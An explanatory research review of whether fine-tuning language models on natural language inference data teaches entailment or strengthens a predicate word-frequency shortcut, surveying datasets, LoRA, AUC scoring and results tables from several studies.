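# Does fine-tuning language models on entailment data teach inference or strengthen a word-frequency shortcut?

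## Entailment, fine-tuning and the word-frequency cue

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one statement, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. If it does, the premise entails the hypothesis. Researchers have used the task for two decades to test how well software handles meaning, and they also train language models on it. Models trained this way usually do better on some entailment tests, but researchers disagree about what the models learned that explains the improvement.

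"Follows" has a loose, everyday sense here. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini organised the first shared competition on the task for the PASCAL research network. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), they counted a hypothesis as entailed if people would typically infer it from the premise, using ordinary background knowledge. By that standard, "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" entails "Peugeot manufactures cars", although the second doesn't follow logically from the first. Their annotators also accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. An NLI label is therefore a judgement about what a sensible reader would conclude, and sensible readers sometimes disagree.

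Many entailments are directional, meaning that they hold in one direction only. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the premise "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails the hypothesis "Whiskey contains alcohol". The reverse fails because a drink can contain alcohol and still be mostly water. The two sentences differ only in the predicate, the verb or verbal phrase that relates whiskey to alcohol. Directional pairs are a stricter test than paraphrases because a model that detected only a shared topic would predict entailment in both directions and be wrong half the time.

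### The datasets

RTE (Recognising Textual Entailment) is the oldest of the relevant datasets and grew out of the PASCAL competitions. For the first competition, annotators collected pairs mostly from news text, choosing cases typical of applications such as question answering and translation, and aimed for equal numbers of true and false entailments. People now train on the version from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which merged the data of four competitions into a set with two labels and only about 2,500 training pairs.

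SNLI is far larger, at about 570,000 pairs, and crowd workers wrote its hypotheses. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed each worker the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. These became the entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a definitely true caption. That example goes from the specific to the general, and workers had reason to do the same, because the surest way to write something true is to say less than the original caption did.

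*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) applied the same method to a wider range of text. Its corpus, MNLI, has 433,000 sentence pairs, with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. For each premise, workers wrote one sentence that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

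In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset by giving each worker a passage and a target label and asking for a hypothesis that a trained model would misclassify. Other people then checked that the target label was right. The team ran three rounds, each against a stronger model than the last, and built the test sets entirely from verified model errors.

Most of the argument relies on the last dataset, Levy/Holt. In *Annotating Relation Inference in Context via Question Answering*, Levy and Dagan (2016) started from simple factual questions and used software to retrieve short assertions that might answer them. Annotators marked the assertions that did. If "chocolate is made from the cocoa bean" answers "Which food is included in chocolate?", then "is made from" entails "is included in" in that context. The premise and hypothesis share the same two entities,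 so the label depends only on the predicates. To keep annotators from relying on general knowledge, Levy and Dagan replaced the answer with its type. For example, annotators saw "[COUNTRY] invaded Ethiopia" and had to decide whether it answered the question of which country borders Ethiopia.

The crowd workers were good at spotting related predicates but poor at judging the direction of entailment. Holt (2019), in *Probabilistic Models of Relational Implication*, had three expert annotators recheck 150 pairs that the crowd had marked as entailments. The experts upheld only 53%, and 49 of the 150 held only in the opposite direction. For instance, the crowd had accepted that a disease that can present with fever causes fever. Holt therefore had new workers judge every supposed entailment in both directions, one straight after the other, and agreement with experts rose to 95%. This is why Levy/Holt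 includes each such pair with its converse. Most researchers are interested in the directional subset, where exactly one of the two directions holds. The test portion of this subset used in *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (Li et al., 2022) has 892 entailments and their 892 converses. The subset also has flaws, since some labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

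### Fine-tuning and prompting

Pretraining first trains a language model on an enormous amount of ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it further on examples with known answers. For each entailment example, the model receives a premise and hypothesis and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the recorded answer more probable. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) report the central experiment here in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*. They wrote each training pair as "If [premise], then [hypothesis]", asked whether that was true or false, and went through the training data twelve times.

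They did not adjust all the weights. Like most people who fine-tune on a limited budget they used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced as a way to avoid retraining every number in a very large model. The original weights stay frozen and training adds a small correction beside them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, and $x$ is its input, the output becomes

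$$y = Wx + BAx$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $k$ or $d$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Cheng and colleagues set $r$ to 8. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns that means learning 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, one for every 256. As *BaLoRA* (2026), which describes a later variant, explains, $B$ usually starts out as all zeros, so at the first step the adapter contributes nothing and the model behaves exactly as it did before.

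Few-shot prompting does not change a model's weights. The user puts a few solved examples before the question, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the technique as a way to activate what the model learned in pretraining, and both sides of this dispute treat it roughly that way. The models McKenna and colleagues tested did badly without examples, sometimes near chance, so the researchers included four.

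Cheng and colleagues also used four examples in their prompt. Two are labelled true: if Google bought YouTube, then Google owns YouTube, and if John drove to the mall, then John went to the mall. The other two are the converses, labelled false. The examples show the model that direction matters. They also include a true inference from a rarer verb, "drove", to a more common one, "went".

A before-and-after comparison gives the same test items to a model without its adapter and with it. Developers have usually already trained the "untuned" model in these studies to follow instructions, so it lacks only the NLI training under study. When the prompt and items are held fixed, a difference in scores comes from the adapter, and so from the training that produced it. The total score doesn't show what the model learned from that training, because it could improve by the same amount either by getting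 better at reading sentences or by finding a trick that happens to suit the test.

### The frequency cue

Such a trick is usually called a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. The term is a criticism because of that failure.

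The possible shortcut here is word frequency. Cheng and colleagues measured how common the predicates are in RTE, MNLI, Levy/Holt and a further training set built from automatically extracted predicate rules. In all four, the entailed hypotheses had more frequent predicates than their premises, on average. This pattern, called the frequency cue, probably arises because more general words tend to be more common. For example, sprinting entails running, and "ran" is both more general and more common than "sprinted". The frequency cue is a property of the data, and it takes an experiment to show whether a given model uses it in place of the meaning of the two statements, which would be frequency reliance.

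To measure the cue, Cheng and colleagues looked up the verbal predicates in a library of word frequencies, ignored the entities, averaged within each statement and subtracted:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{Freq}(\text{hypothesis}) - \text{Freq}(\text{premise})$$

McKenna and colleagues measured how often phrases appeared in Google's scanned books, averaged over 1950 to 2019, and set aside the third of items where the two frequencies were roughly equal.

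A model could label pairs using only this difference, answering "entailed" when it is positive and "not entailed" when it is negative. With invented frequencies of 1 for "consists chiefly of" in the whiskey premise and 40 for "contains" in the hypothesis, the difference is +39 and the model answers "entailed". When the pair is reversed, the difference is −39 and the model answers "not entailed". Both answers are correct, even though the model only compares frequencies and does not use the fact that being mostly alcohol is a stronger claim than containing some. Items like these, where following the cue gives the right label, are consistent items.

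Buying is one way of acquiring, so the premise "Anna bought a house" entails the hypothesis "Anna acquired a house", but "bought" is the more common verb. If "bought" scores 50 and "acquired" scores 10, the difference is −40 and the model wrongly answers "not entailed". If the sentences are swapped, the model answers "entailed", which is also wrong because Anna could have inherited the house. These are adversarial items, on which the cue yields the wrong label.

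In both examples, the item and its converse are in the same group. This always happens with directional pairs, because swapping the statements flips both the label and the sign of the frequency difference. So if a researcher divides the directional subset of Levy/Holt into consistent and adversarial items, each part is still half entailments and half non-entailments, and a model cannot gain on either part by giving one answer more often.

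The gap is a model's score on the consistent items minus its score on the adversarial ones. In simple accuracy, the frequency-only model has a gap of 100 points. A model that went by meaning alone would have a gap of about zero if the two groups were otherwise equally hard, an assumption that needs checking.

### Scoring

Most of the studies report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC) rather than accuracy. This measure uses the model's confidence in each answer, which McKenna and colleagues converted to a score between 0 and 1. A model that chose "entailment" with probability 0.9 scored 0.95 on that item, and one that chose another option with the same probability scored 0.05. Every score above a chosen threshold counts as a "yes". Precision is the share of those yeses that really are entailments, and recall is the share of all entailments that get a yes. A stricter threshold tends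 to raise precision and lower recall. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives the curve, and the area under it summarizes how well the model ranks true entailments above false ones.

AUC has an awkward feature, which is that the score for guessing depends on the test set. A model that guesses at random gets a precision equal to the share of entailments in the data, so its AUC is about 0.5 where half the items are entailments and about 0.2 where a fifth are. Li and colleagues proposed a correction, normalised AUC:

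$$\text{AUC}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \xi}{1 - \xi}$$

where $\xi$ is the random baseline, that is, the share of entailments. Chance becomes 0 and perfection becomes 1, or 100 when written as a percentage. (Strictly, the AUC in the formula counts only the part of the curve where precision is above $\xi$.) Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.8. On a balanced test set its normalised score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. On a set with one entailment in five it is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75, a better performance from the same raw figure.

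The scale also matters when comparing gaps between papers. McKenna and colleagues report normalised AUC, while Cheng and colleagues report their scores simply as AUC. On balanced data, normalisation doubles every difference, so a 10-point gap in plain AUC is equivalent to a 20-point gap in normalised AUC.

### The question and three answers

When fine-tuning on NLI data raises a model's score on an entailment test, has the model become better at inference, or does it rely more on which predicate is more common?

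One answer is that fine-tuning teaches the model to judge better what follows from a premise, and that its higher scores are evidence of this.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning has mostly strengthened a word-frequency shortcut. The gains would then come from items where the position of the more common predicate happens to match the correct answer, and the model would stay weak, or get weaker, on items where it doesn't.

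A third answer is that models do learn the frequency pattern, but that it is more than a trick, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones and entailment often runs from specific to general.

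## The view that fine-tuning teaches inference

Suppose a model reads that Elon Musk was the Governor of Paris and has to judge whether it follows that he is a politician from Paris. Both statements are false, so the model can't answer from remembered facts about him. It needs to know that governors are politicians and, for the reversed question, that many politicians are not governors. On this view, if fine-tuning improves a model's answers to questions like these, it has taught the model something about entailment.

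The example and the best evidence for the argument come from *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025). Cheng and Steedman also wrote the frequency study, published two months later, so largely the same group supplied the main evidence for both opposing views. In the earlier paper, Cheng, Li and colleagues wanted to reduce attestation bias, which McKenna and colleagues had described in 2023. This is the tendency to answer "entailed" because the hypothesis resembles something the model has memorized as true. They proposed training on valid inferences between mostly untrue statements, so that memorized facts wouldn't help and the model would have to learn how the predicates relate.

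### Training on invented statements

An entailment graph is a collection of rules about predicates, such as the rule that a person who visited a location went to that location. Cheng and colleagues extracted their rules automatically from NewsSpike, a corpus built to include articles from different outlets about the same events.

A parser first broke the sentences into predicates and their two arguments, usually nouns. A second program matched each argument to an entry in the Freebase database, which supplied a type such as "person" or "location". The researchers then scored pairs of predicates by how they occurred with the same entities, assuming that such predicates describe the same event. If some articles report that a politician was assassinated in a city and others report that the same politician died there, "was assassinated in" and "died in" count as related. No human labelled the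 pairs. This saves annotation work, but a "positive" pair is then one with a high score, which is only a proxy for entailment.

They took 5,500 positive pairs from these rules and made 5,500 negative pairs by substituting other predicates that take the same types of argument. They then filled each rule with random entities of the right types, drawn from a list of 48 types. The rule about assassination became "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London", which entails "Steve Jobs died in London" even though both sentences are false.

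Finally, they turned each pair into a true-or-false question with its answer and used these to train LoRA adapters for four models: LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-3-70B from Meta, Mistral-7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The adapters had the same rank and number of training passes as in the later frequency study. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

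The models may have learned only the format of the questions. To check, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the predicates among the training pairs, which produced nonsense such as an assassination in London entailing a birth in London. LLaMA-3-8B's AUC on the directional part of Levy/Holt was 66.87 before tuning, 73.69 after tuning on the real rules and 51.03, about chance, after tuning on the shuffled ones. So the pairing of predicates matters, and format alone can't explain the gain. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models are learning entailment. But random shuffling presumably also breaks up any tendency for the entailed hypotheses to have the more common predicates, so a model that had learned only that tendency from the real rules would also do worse when trained on the shuffled ones.

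### Less reliance on remembered facts

To measure attestation bias, the researchers borrowed a test from McKenna and colleagues. They took items from Levy/Holt and replaced the premise's predicate with a random one, keeping the entities and the hypothesis. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush lives in Texas", which doesn't entail that Bush is a politician from Texas. Nearly every item made this way should get the answer "not entailed". (McKenna and colleagues had checked a set by hand and found that 9.6% were true entailments by accident.)

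They also showed the model each hypothesis without a premise and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. A hypothesis that the model called true counted as attested. The bias score is the difference between two rates:

$$\text{AttBias} = P(\text{entailed} \mid \text{attested}) - P(\text{entailed} \mid \text{not attested})$$

If a model answers "entailed" on 60% of items with attested hypotheses and on 37% of the others, its score is the difference, 23. A model that did not use its memory would score about 0.

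Fine-tuning on the entailment-graph data lowered the score from 23.12 to 5.99 for LLaMA-3-8B, from 32.98 to 13.0 for Mistral-7B and from 19.20 to 8.34 for LLaMA-3-70B. Using 18,000 training pairs instead of 11,000 lowered the two LLaMA models' scores further, to 4.87 and 5.81. This is strong evidence that the models came to rely less on memorization.

It is weaker evidence that they learned to use the premise. The score is the difference between two rates, so it can be low when both are high, as they were here. After tuning, all four models still answered "entailed" on about 40% or more of the random-premise items with attested hypotheses. None had a bias score above 13, so the rate for unattested hypotheses must have been above 25% for every model. The tuned models treated remembered and unremembered statements more alike, but they often answered "entailed" when the premise didn't support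 the hypothesis.

### The same inferences with other names

The second experiment tested whether the tuned models were better at entailment itself. Cheng and colleagues used the original Levy/Holt items and two altered versions, in which they replaced the entities with others of the same type. One version took its replacements from the rarest 5% of entities in a decade of news text ("Jan Hus was the Governor of Svaneti"), and the other from the most common 5%, such as Musk and Paris.

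The types matter because they fix the sense of the verb. Running a company is different from running software, so replacing a company with a program could change what the sentence entails. If the type stays the same, the label should too. Liu, Li and colleagues had already used this principle in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) to generate alternative versions of a question. Cheng and colleagues checked 50 of the altered Levy/Holt items by hand and found all of them sound.

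SNLI's captions rarely contain names, so for that dataset ChatGPT found things mentioned in both the premise and the hypothesis and replaced them, for example by changing an apple that John gives Mary to a book. Across the altered datasets, the models classified only 0.89% of the hypotheses as true.

The table gives the AUC of each model before and after tuning.

| Model | Levy/Holt | Levy/Holt, rare names | Levy/Holt, common names | SNLI | SNLI, swapped |
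|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 69.25 → 71.49 | 66.17 → 67.37 | 61.04 → 68.92 | 85.06 → 85.80 | 76.13 → 77.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.78 → 72.82 | 61.27 → 71.20 | 59.96 → 72.27 | 85.47 → 85.64 | 78.17 → 80.43 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 66.87 → 73.69 | 61.80 → 71.27 | 59.05 → 70.96 | 87.49 → 86.62 | 78.31 → 80.03 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 77.40 → 77.46 | 71.99 → 76.14 | 69.55 → 76.71 | 90.01 → 89.85 | 80.26 → 83.29 |

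The gains on Levy/Holt with common names are large. LLaMA-3-8B improves by almost 12 points and ends up slightly ahead of the untuned LLaMA-3-70B, a model nearly nine times its size. Memorized facts can't explain this. The premise and hypothesis about Musk are both false, whichever order they appear in, so facts about him don't indicate which one entails the other. The model also can't have seen the test items before, because the researchers had just created them.

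Entity substitution doesn't change the frequency of the predicates, however. If perfume replaces whiskey in the earlier example, the two predicates stay the same and the difference in their frequencies is still +39. Every altered item keeps its original value on the measure Cheng and colleagues used in the later study. A model that compared only predicate frequencies would get the same score on all three versions of Levy/Holt.

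This makes one of the more impressive patterns in the table ambiguous. Switching to common names lowers the untuned models' scores by between 8 and 10 points and the tuned models' scores by less than 3. For Mistral-7B, the drop shrinks from 9.82 points to 0.55 after fine-tuning. A model would be this steady whether it had learned to judge the predicates by their meaning or by how common they are.

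The largest model's results raise a different doubt. Tuning barely changed LLaMA-3-70B's score on the original Levy/Holt items (77.40 to 77.46) but added 7 points with common names. The model seems to have already been able to judge these inferences about as well as it ever would, and tuning seems to have stopped unfamiliar combinations of names from interfering. That is useful, but "teaches inference" overstates it. This explanation fits the smaller models less well, because they also improved on the original items.

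A comparison with step-by-step reasoning gives the teaching view some help here. Cheng and colleagues also prompted the untuned models with worked examples that analysed the premise, then the hypothesis, then the relation between them. This cut LLaMA-3-8B's attestation bias to 13.94, but its AUC on Levy/Holt fell to 62.40. So weaker reliance on memory doesn't automatically bring a better score, and tuning must have done something more. (The comparison may be a little unfair to reasoning. A model that has just argued for an answer tends to be very sure of it, and AUC rewards degrees of confidence.)

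On the original SNLI, tuning barely changed the scores. Two models improved by less than a point and two got slightly worse, including LLaMA-3-8B, which went from 87.49 to 86.62. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen SNLI in pretraining, which would inflate the untuned scores. As evidence, they cite the gains of 2 to 3 points from tuning on the swapped version. Pretraining exposure may partly explain the result, but the tuned models also scored 5 to 8 points lower on the swapped version than on the original. Either they still benefited from having seen SNLI, or ChatGPT's rewriting made the items harder for some other reason.

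The small effect on SNLI matters because SNLI resembles the training data less than Levy/Holt does. Levy/Holt items closely resemble the training pairs, with two entities joined by a predicate in each statement, whereas one SNLI caption can follow from another for many reasons that have little to do with verbs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they trained for a single task and can't say whether the benefit would carry over to others.

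### Transfer to other datasets and tasks

If NLI training teaches inference, the skill should carry over to datasets that other people built with different methods. A high score on held-out items from the training corpus is weak evidence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, a 2026 review, reports that fine-tuned models generally reach human level on such items. It also describes experiments in which BERT, an early language model, was trained on sentence pairs corrupted into nonsense and still scored unreasonably well on meaningful ones.

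The most favourable result for this view comes from using NLI models to sort texts into categories. The text serves as the premise, and each possible label becomes a hypothesis, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive". The model picks the label with the highest entailment score. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested this on 22 datasets covering sentiment, topic, intent and emotion, none of which the models had trained on. It measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across labels, with 1 as a perfect score. DeBERTa-v3-large, a model that reads text but doesn't write it, scored 0.27 without NLI training and 0.59 after training on five NLI datasets. On sentiment alone, its score rose from 0.34 to 0.90.

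A preference for common words could not produce that result. The competing hypotheses are the same for every review, so a model that looked only at frequency would give every review the same label and score about a third on a balanced two-way test. The trained model must be using the premise, but it may not be inferring anything from it, because recognising that a review and the word "positive" go together may be enough. Rerankers, which learn to judge whether a document is relevant to a search query, do this task as well or better. The best reached 0.72, though it was a much larger model. The untuned score is also a poor baseline, because Aarab had to get it by comparing the model's internal representations of text and label, which the model's training had not prepared it for.

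Results on other NLI datasets vary widely. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on just 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI. They then tested the models on seven other datasets with two labels each, so chance is 50%. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI, 76.8% on SciTail, which comes from school science questions, and 70.7% on RTE. It scored near chance on ANLI (53.0%) and on PAWS (49.7%), whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The largest OLMo2 model did much better on PAWS (69.6%) and much worse on SciTail (60.7%).

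Boglioni and colleagues then examined how the scores changed during training. They subtracted the part of each score that progress on the training dataset predicted, and checked whether the remainders for the other datasets rose and fell together. Depending on the model, the remainders sometimes moved together and sometimes in opposite directions. If fine-tuning were building one general ability to infer, one would expect the datasets to improve together more often, although 128 examples is a small amount of training data.

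Transfer is easier between genres of the same corpus. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned on MNLI did about as well on new genres as on familiar ones, and better overall than models given examples only in the prompt. But crowd workers followed the same instructions when writing hypotheses for every MNLI genre, so writing habits that reveal the label would transfer just as well as an understanding of entailment.

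More capable models can lose accuracy after the same kind of training. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned three commercial models on 10,000 SNLI examples. They divided their other test sets into a challenging group, which included ANLI, and a standard group, which included MNLI. For two of the models, they compared accuracy before and after tuning.

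| Model | SNLI | Challenging sets | Standard sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.02 → 92.47 | 64.75 → 59.62 | 83.03 → 79.63 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 82.39 → 92.61 | 76.85 → 65.90 | 79.15 → 81.38 |

After fine-tuning, Gemini gained 10 points on SNLI and lost 11 on the challenging sets, which is hard to describe as learning to infer. The models seem to have learned how SNLI's writers and annotators behave, and to have lost some of their earlier ability. When Stacey and colleagues replaced some of the training examples with longer, more complicated synthetic ones, Gemini recovered to 68.72% on the challenging sets, still well below its score before fine-tuning.

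The choice of training data affects other tasks too. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-7B to give a label and an explanation, using 128 examples per label from either a version of SNLI or a fact-checking dataset. They tested both models on 19 other datasets, including some where the task is to spot claims in a summary that the original article doesn't support. The SNLI model averaged a macro-F1 of 55.7 out of 100, and the fact-checking model averaged 63.2. The fact-checking model scored higher even on the nine NLI datasets, with 61.0 to the SNLI model's 55.0.

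*Pushing the boundary on NLI* (2025) trained models on NLI data with reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. The model writes out its reasoning before answering and needs no human-written explanations to learn from. The paper reports consistent gains for models with 7 to 32 billion weights, with training data that included ANLI. This gives some support to the broader idea that models can learn inference from labelled pairs. But the frequency dispute is about models that simply learn to reproduce the labels, and we can infer little about them from these results.

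The newest evidence on supervised training covers much stronger models. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, built a Hebrew NLI dataset from existing Hebrew question-answering, summarisation and paraphrase data, and compared it with HebNLI, a machine translation of MNLI. They fine-tuned six text-generating models on 15,000 HebNLI examples and tested them on the five parts of the new dataset. The weakest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved on four of the five parts, by 0.08 to 0.38 macro-F1. The strongest, gemma-4-31B, got worse on all five, by 0.05 to 0.46.

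Training in the other direction produced a similar order of gains and losses. After tuning on the native data, the weakest model gained an average of 0.086 on HebNLI and gemma-4-31B lost 0.075. The pattern is loose, with only six models, but LLaMA-3-70B's failure to improve on Levy/Holt fits it. NLI training appears to help most when a model can't yet do the task, and a model that already does it well has more to lose from learning one dataset's conventions.

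Most of the damage in Hebrew came from models labelling neutral items as contradictions. The three strongest models did this with only 2 to 3% of neutral items before tuning, but with 59 to 75% afterwards. Their accuracy at telling entailment from contradiction fell by no more than 0.11. Keinan and Tsarfaty made their neutral items by pairing a premise with a similar sentence from a different document, and they didn't test whether their idea of "neutral" or HebNLI's is better. Labelling a neutral item as a contradiction wouldn't affect the score on a two-label test like Levy/Holt, where both labels count as "not entailed".

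## The view that fine-tuning strengthens a frequency shortcut

LLaMA-3-8B gained almost 7 points on Levy/Holt's directional pairs after training on the entailment-graph data. If it had learned what the predicates imply, it should have improved whether or not the more common predicate was in the expected place. Cheng and colleagues scored the two cases separately in their frequency study. The model improved by 11.2 points when the more common predicate was in the expected place (consistent items) and by 0.8 points when it was not (adversarial items).

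The study grew out of the group's own puzzling finding, reported by Cheng and colleagues in March 2025, that training on false statements about random entities helps. Li and colleagues had argued in 2022 that models gain from inference data by overfitting to accidental patterns in it, and McKenna and colleagues had found that untuned models already did better on items that followed a frequency pattern. Neither paper explained Cheng's result. Word frequency could explain it, because swapping in random entities doesn't change the verbs or their frequencies.

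### The cue in the training data

The table gives average predicate frequencies, which Cheng and colleagues took from WordFreq, a library that combines word counts from several kinds of text. They multiplied every figure by 1,000 to make the differences easier to see, so only the comparisons between figures matter here.

| Dataset | Entailed pairs: premise | Entailed pairs: hypothesis | Other pairs: premise | Other pairs: hypothesis |
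|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment-graph data | 36.05 | 209.1 | 109.35 | 32.84 |
| Levy/Holt | 9.97 | 24.29 | 8.38 | 6.53 |
| RTE | 60.89 | 62.24 | 73.01 | 60.09 |
| MNLI | 69.30 | 72.71 | 69.10 | 65.80 |

The cue also works in reverse in all four datasets, where hypotheses that aren't entailed have rarer predicates than their premises. But the size of the difference varies widely. In the entailment-graph data, the predicates of entailed hypotheses are nearly six times as common as those of their premises, while in the other pairs the premise's predicates are more than three times as common as the hypothesis's. In MNLI the difference is about 5% either way. In RTE, the predicates of entailed hypotheses are only 2% more common than those of their premises, while those of the other hypotheses are about 18% less common. So most of what a model could learn about frequency from RTE is when to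 answer "not entailed".

Cheng and colleagues are right that the direction of the pattern is consistent, but it is unclear whether a model could learn much from a difference of 2 or 5%. They report only averages, which a few very common verbs can shift substantially, so readers can't tell how often a guess based on frequency would give the right label in MNLI or RTE. On the other hand, their method may understate the frequency cue in these two datasets, because the statements are ordinary sentences, often with several verbs, and averaging over all the verbs dilutes the effect of the one that decides the label.

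The Levy/Holt row probably covers a larger part of the dataset than the directional pairs used for testing. It can't describe those pairs alone, because that subset includes every pair in both directions, and the right half of the row would then contain the same two numbers as the left half, swapped.

### How the models were trained

Cheng and colleagues used the four models from the entailment-graph paper. They trained all four on the entailment-graph data and report scores after RTE or MNLI training for two, LLaMA-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 0.0001. MNLI has three labels but the training questions had two answers, so neutral and contradictory hypotheses presumably both counted as "false".

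Each training answer gave the label and then restated it, for example "Yes, it is true" followed by a statement that the premise entails the hypothesis, but gave no reasons. Training rewards anything that makes the recorded answer more probable. A model could therefore improve by learning that assassinated people die, or by learning that "died" is a more common word than "assassinated". In the entailment-graph data, where the frequency differences are so large, a model could presumably get many answers right from word frequency alone.

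All the models were then tested on Levy/Holt. Each statement in this dataset has a single predicate, which makes the frequency comparison much clearer than it would be on RTE or MNLI.

### Right and wrong answers

Cheng and colleagues first separated the items each model got right from those it got wrong and measured how strongly each group followed the cue. For entailed pairs, they subtracted the premise's frequency from the hypothesis's, and for the others they did the reverse. The result is positive if the group followed the cue on average and negative if it went against it.

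| Model and training | Entailed, right | Entailed, wrong | Not entailed, right | Not entailed, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, untuned | 48.6 | 7.35 | 98.79 | 25.88 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, entailment-graph data | 51.35 | −45.73 | 122.6 | 15.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, untuned | 45.57 | 44.32 | 77.23 | 16.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, entailment-graph data | 64.07 | −10.09 | 86.92 | −3.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, RTE | 54.25 | 29.17 | 63.13 | 13.2 |
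| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, MNLI | 51.52 | 4.59 | 78.03 | 28.08 |
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 46.77 | 39.69 | 74.56 | 18.14 |
| Mistral-7B, entailment-graph data | 57.44 | −2.73 | 88.67 | −1.39 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, untuned | 50.83 | 14.49 | 58.19 | 27.28 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, entailment-graph data | 89.4 | −7.58 | 61.89 | −45.21 |

In every row, the items the model got right follow the cue more strongly than the items it got wrong, though the difference is trivial for the untuned DeepSeek model's entailed pairs. Before tuning, even the items the models got wrong followed the cue on average. After tuning on the entailment-graph data, the wrong items went against the cue on average in seven of the eight groups. One would expect this if the models had started to fail mainly where the cue misled them.

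The results for RTE and MNLI are less consistent. On entailed pairs, the contrast between the DeepSeek model's right and wrong answers grew from about 1 to 25 after RTE training and to 47 after MNLI training. On the other pairs, it shrank from about 61 to 50 in both cases. Cheng and colleagues describe the effect as consistently more pronounced after fine-tuning, which is true of the entailment-graph data but, for RTE and MNLI, only of the entailed pairs.

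There is a further difficulty in comparing these groups, which is that their sizes differ. Cheng and colleagues don't give the sizes, but their averages imply them. If all the models judged the same items, each model's right and wrong answers must combine to the same overall average. The premise and hypothesis frequencies they report for each group fit together almost perfectly if entailed premises average about 18 and entailed hypotheses about 64, an overall difference of about 45. For the untuned LLaMA-3-8B, that means it was right on 92% of the entailed pairs:

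$$0.92 \times 48.6 + 0.08 \times 7.35 \approx 45$$

The same calculation gives 27% for the non-entailed pairs, so this model was answering "entailed" to most questions. Tuning hardly changed that (94% for entailed pairs and 28% for non-entailed pairs). The −45.73 figure therefore comes from about 6% of the entailed pairs, so few that a handful of very common verbs could have produced it.

LLaMA-3-70B changed much more. By the same calculation, its accuracy fell from 85% to 55% on the entailed pairs and rose from 58% to 85% on the others. Tuning had made it much less likely to answer "entailed". That shift changes which items it gets wrong, so some of the change in its averages may have nothing to do with frequency.

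### Scores on consistent and adversarial items

AUC avoids this problem because it depends on how a model ranks the items and is unaffected by how readily it answers "entailed". For their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues split Levy/Holt into consistent and adversarial items and calculated AUC on each.

In the example of a consistent item, "The ash is rich with iron" entails "The ash contains iron". In the adversarial example, "Comte taught mathematics" entails "Comte discussed mathematics", but "taught" is more common than "discussed".

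| Model | Training | Consistent | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Untuned | 74.0 | 61.74 | 12.26 |
| | Entailment-graph data | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
| | RTE | 73.97 | 57.49 | 16.48 |
| | MNLI | 72.33 | 58.91 | 13.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | Untuned | 73.51 | 64.99 | 8.52 |
| | Entailment-graph data | 80.8 | 62.18 | 18.62 |
| | RTE | 73.12 | 61.74 | 11.38 |
| | MNLI | 74.09 | 61.85 | 12.24 |
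| Mistral-7B | Untuned | 65.31 | 57.23 | 8.08 |
| | Entailment-graph data | 83.61 | 58.79 | 24.82 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | Untuned | 84.25 | 70.55 | 13.7 |
| | Entailment-graph data | 85.25 | 69.67 | 15.58 |

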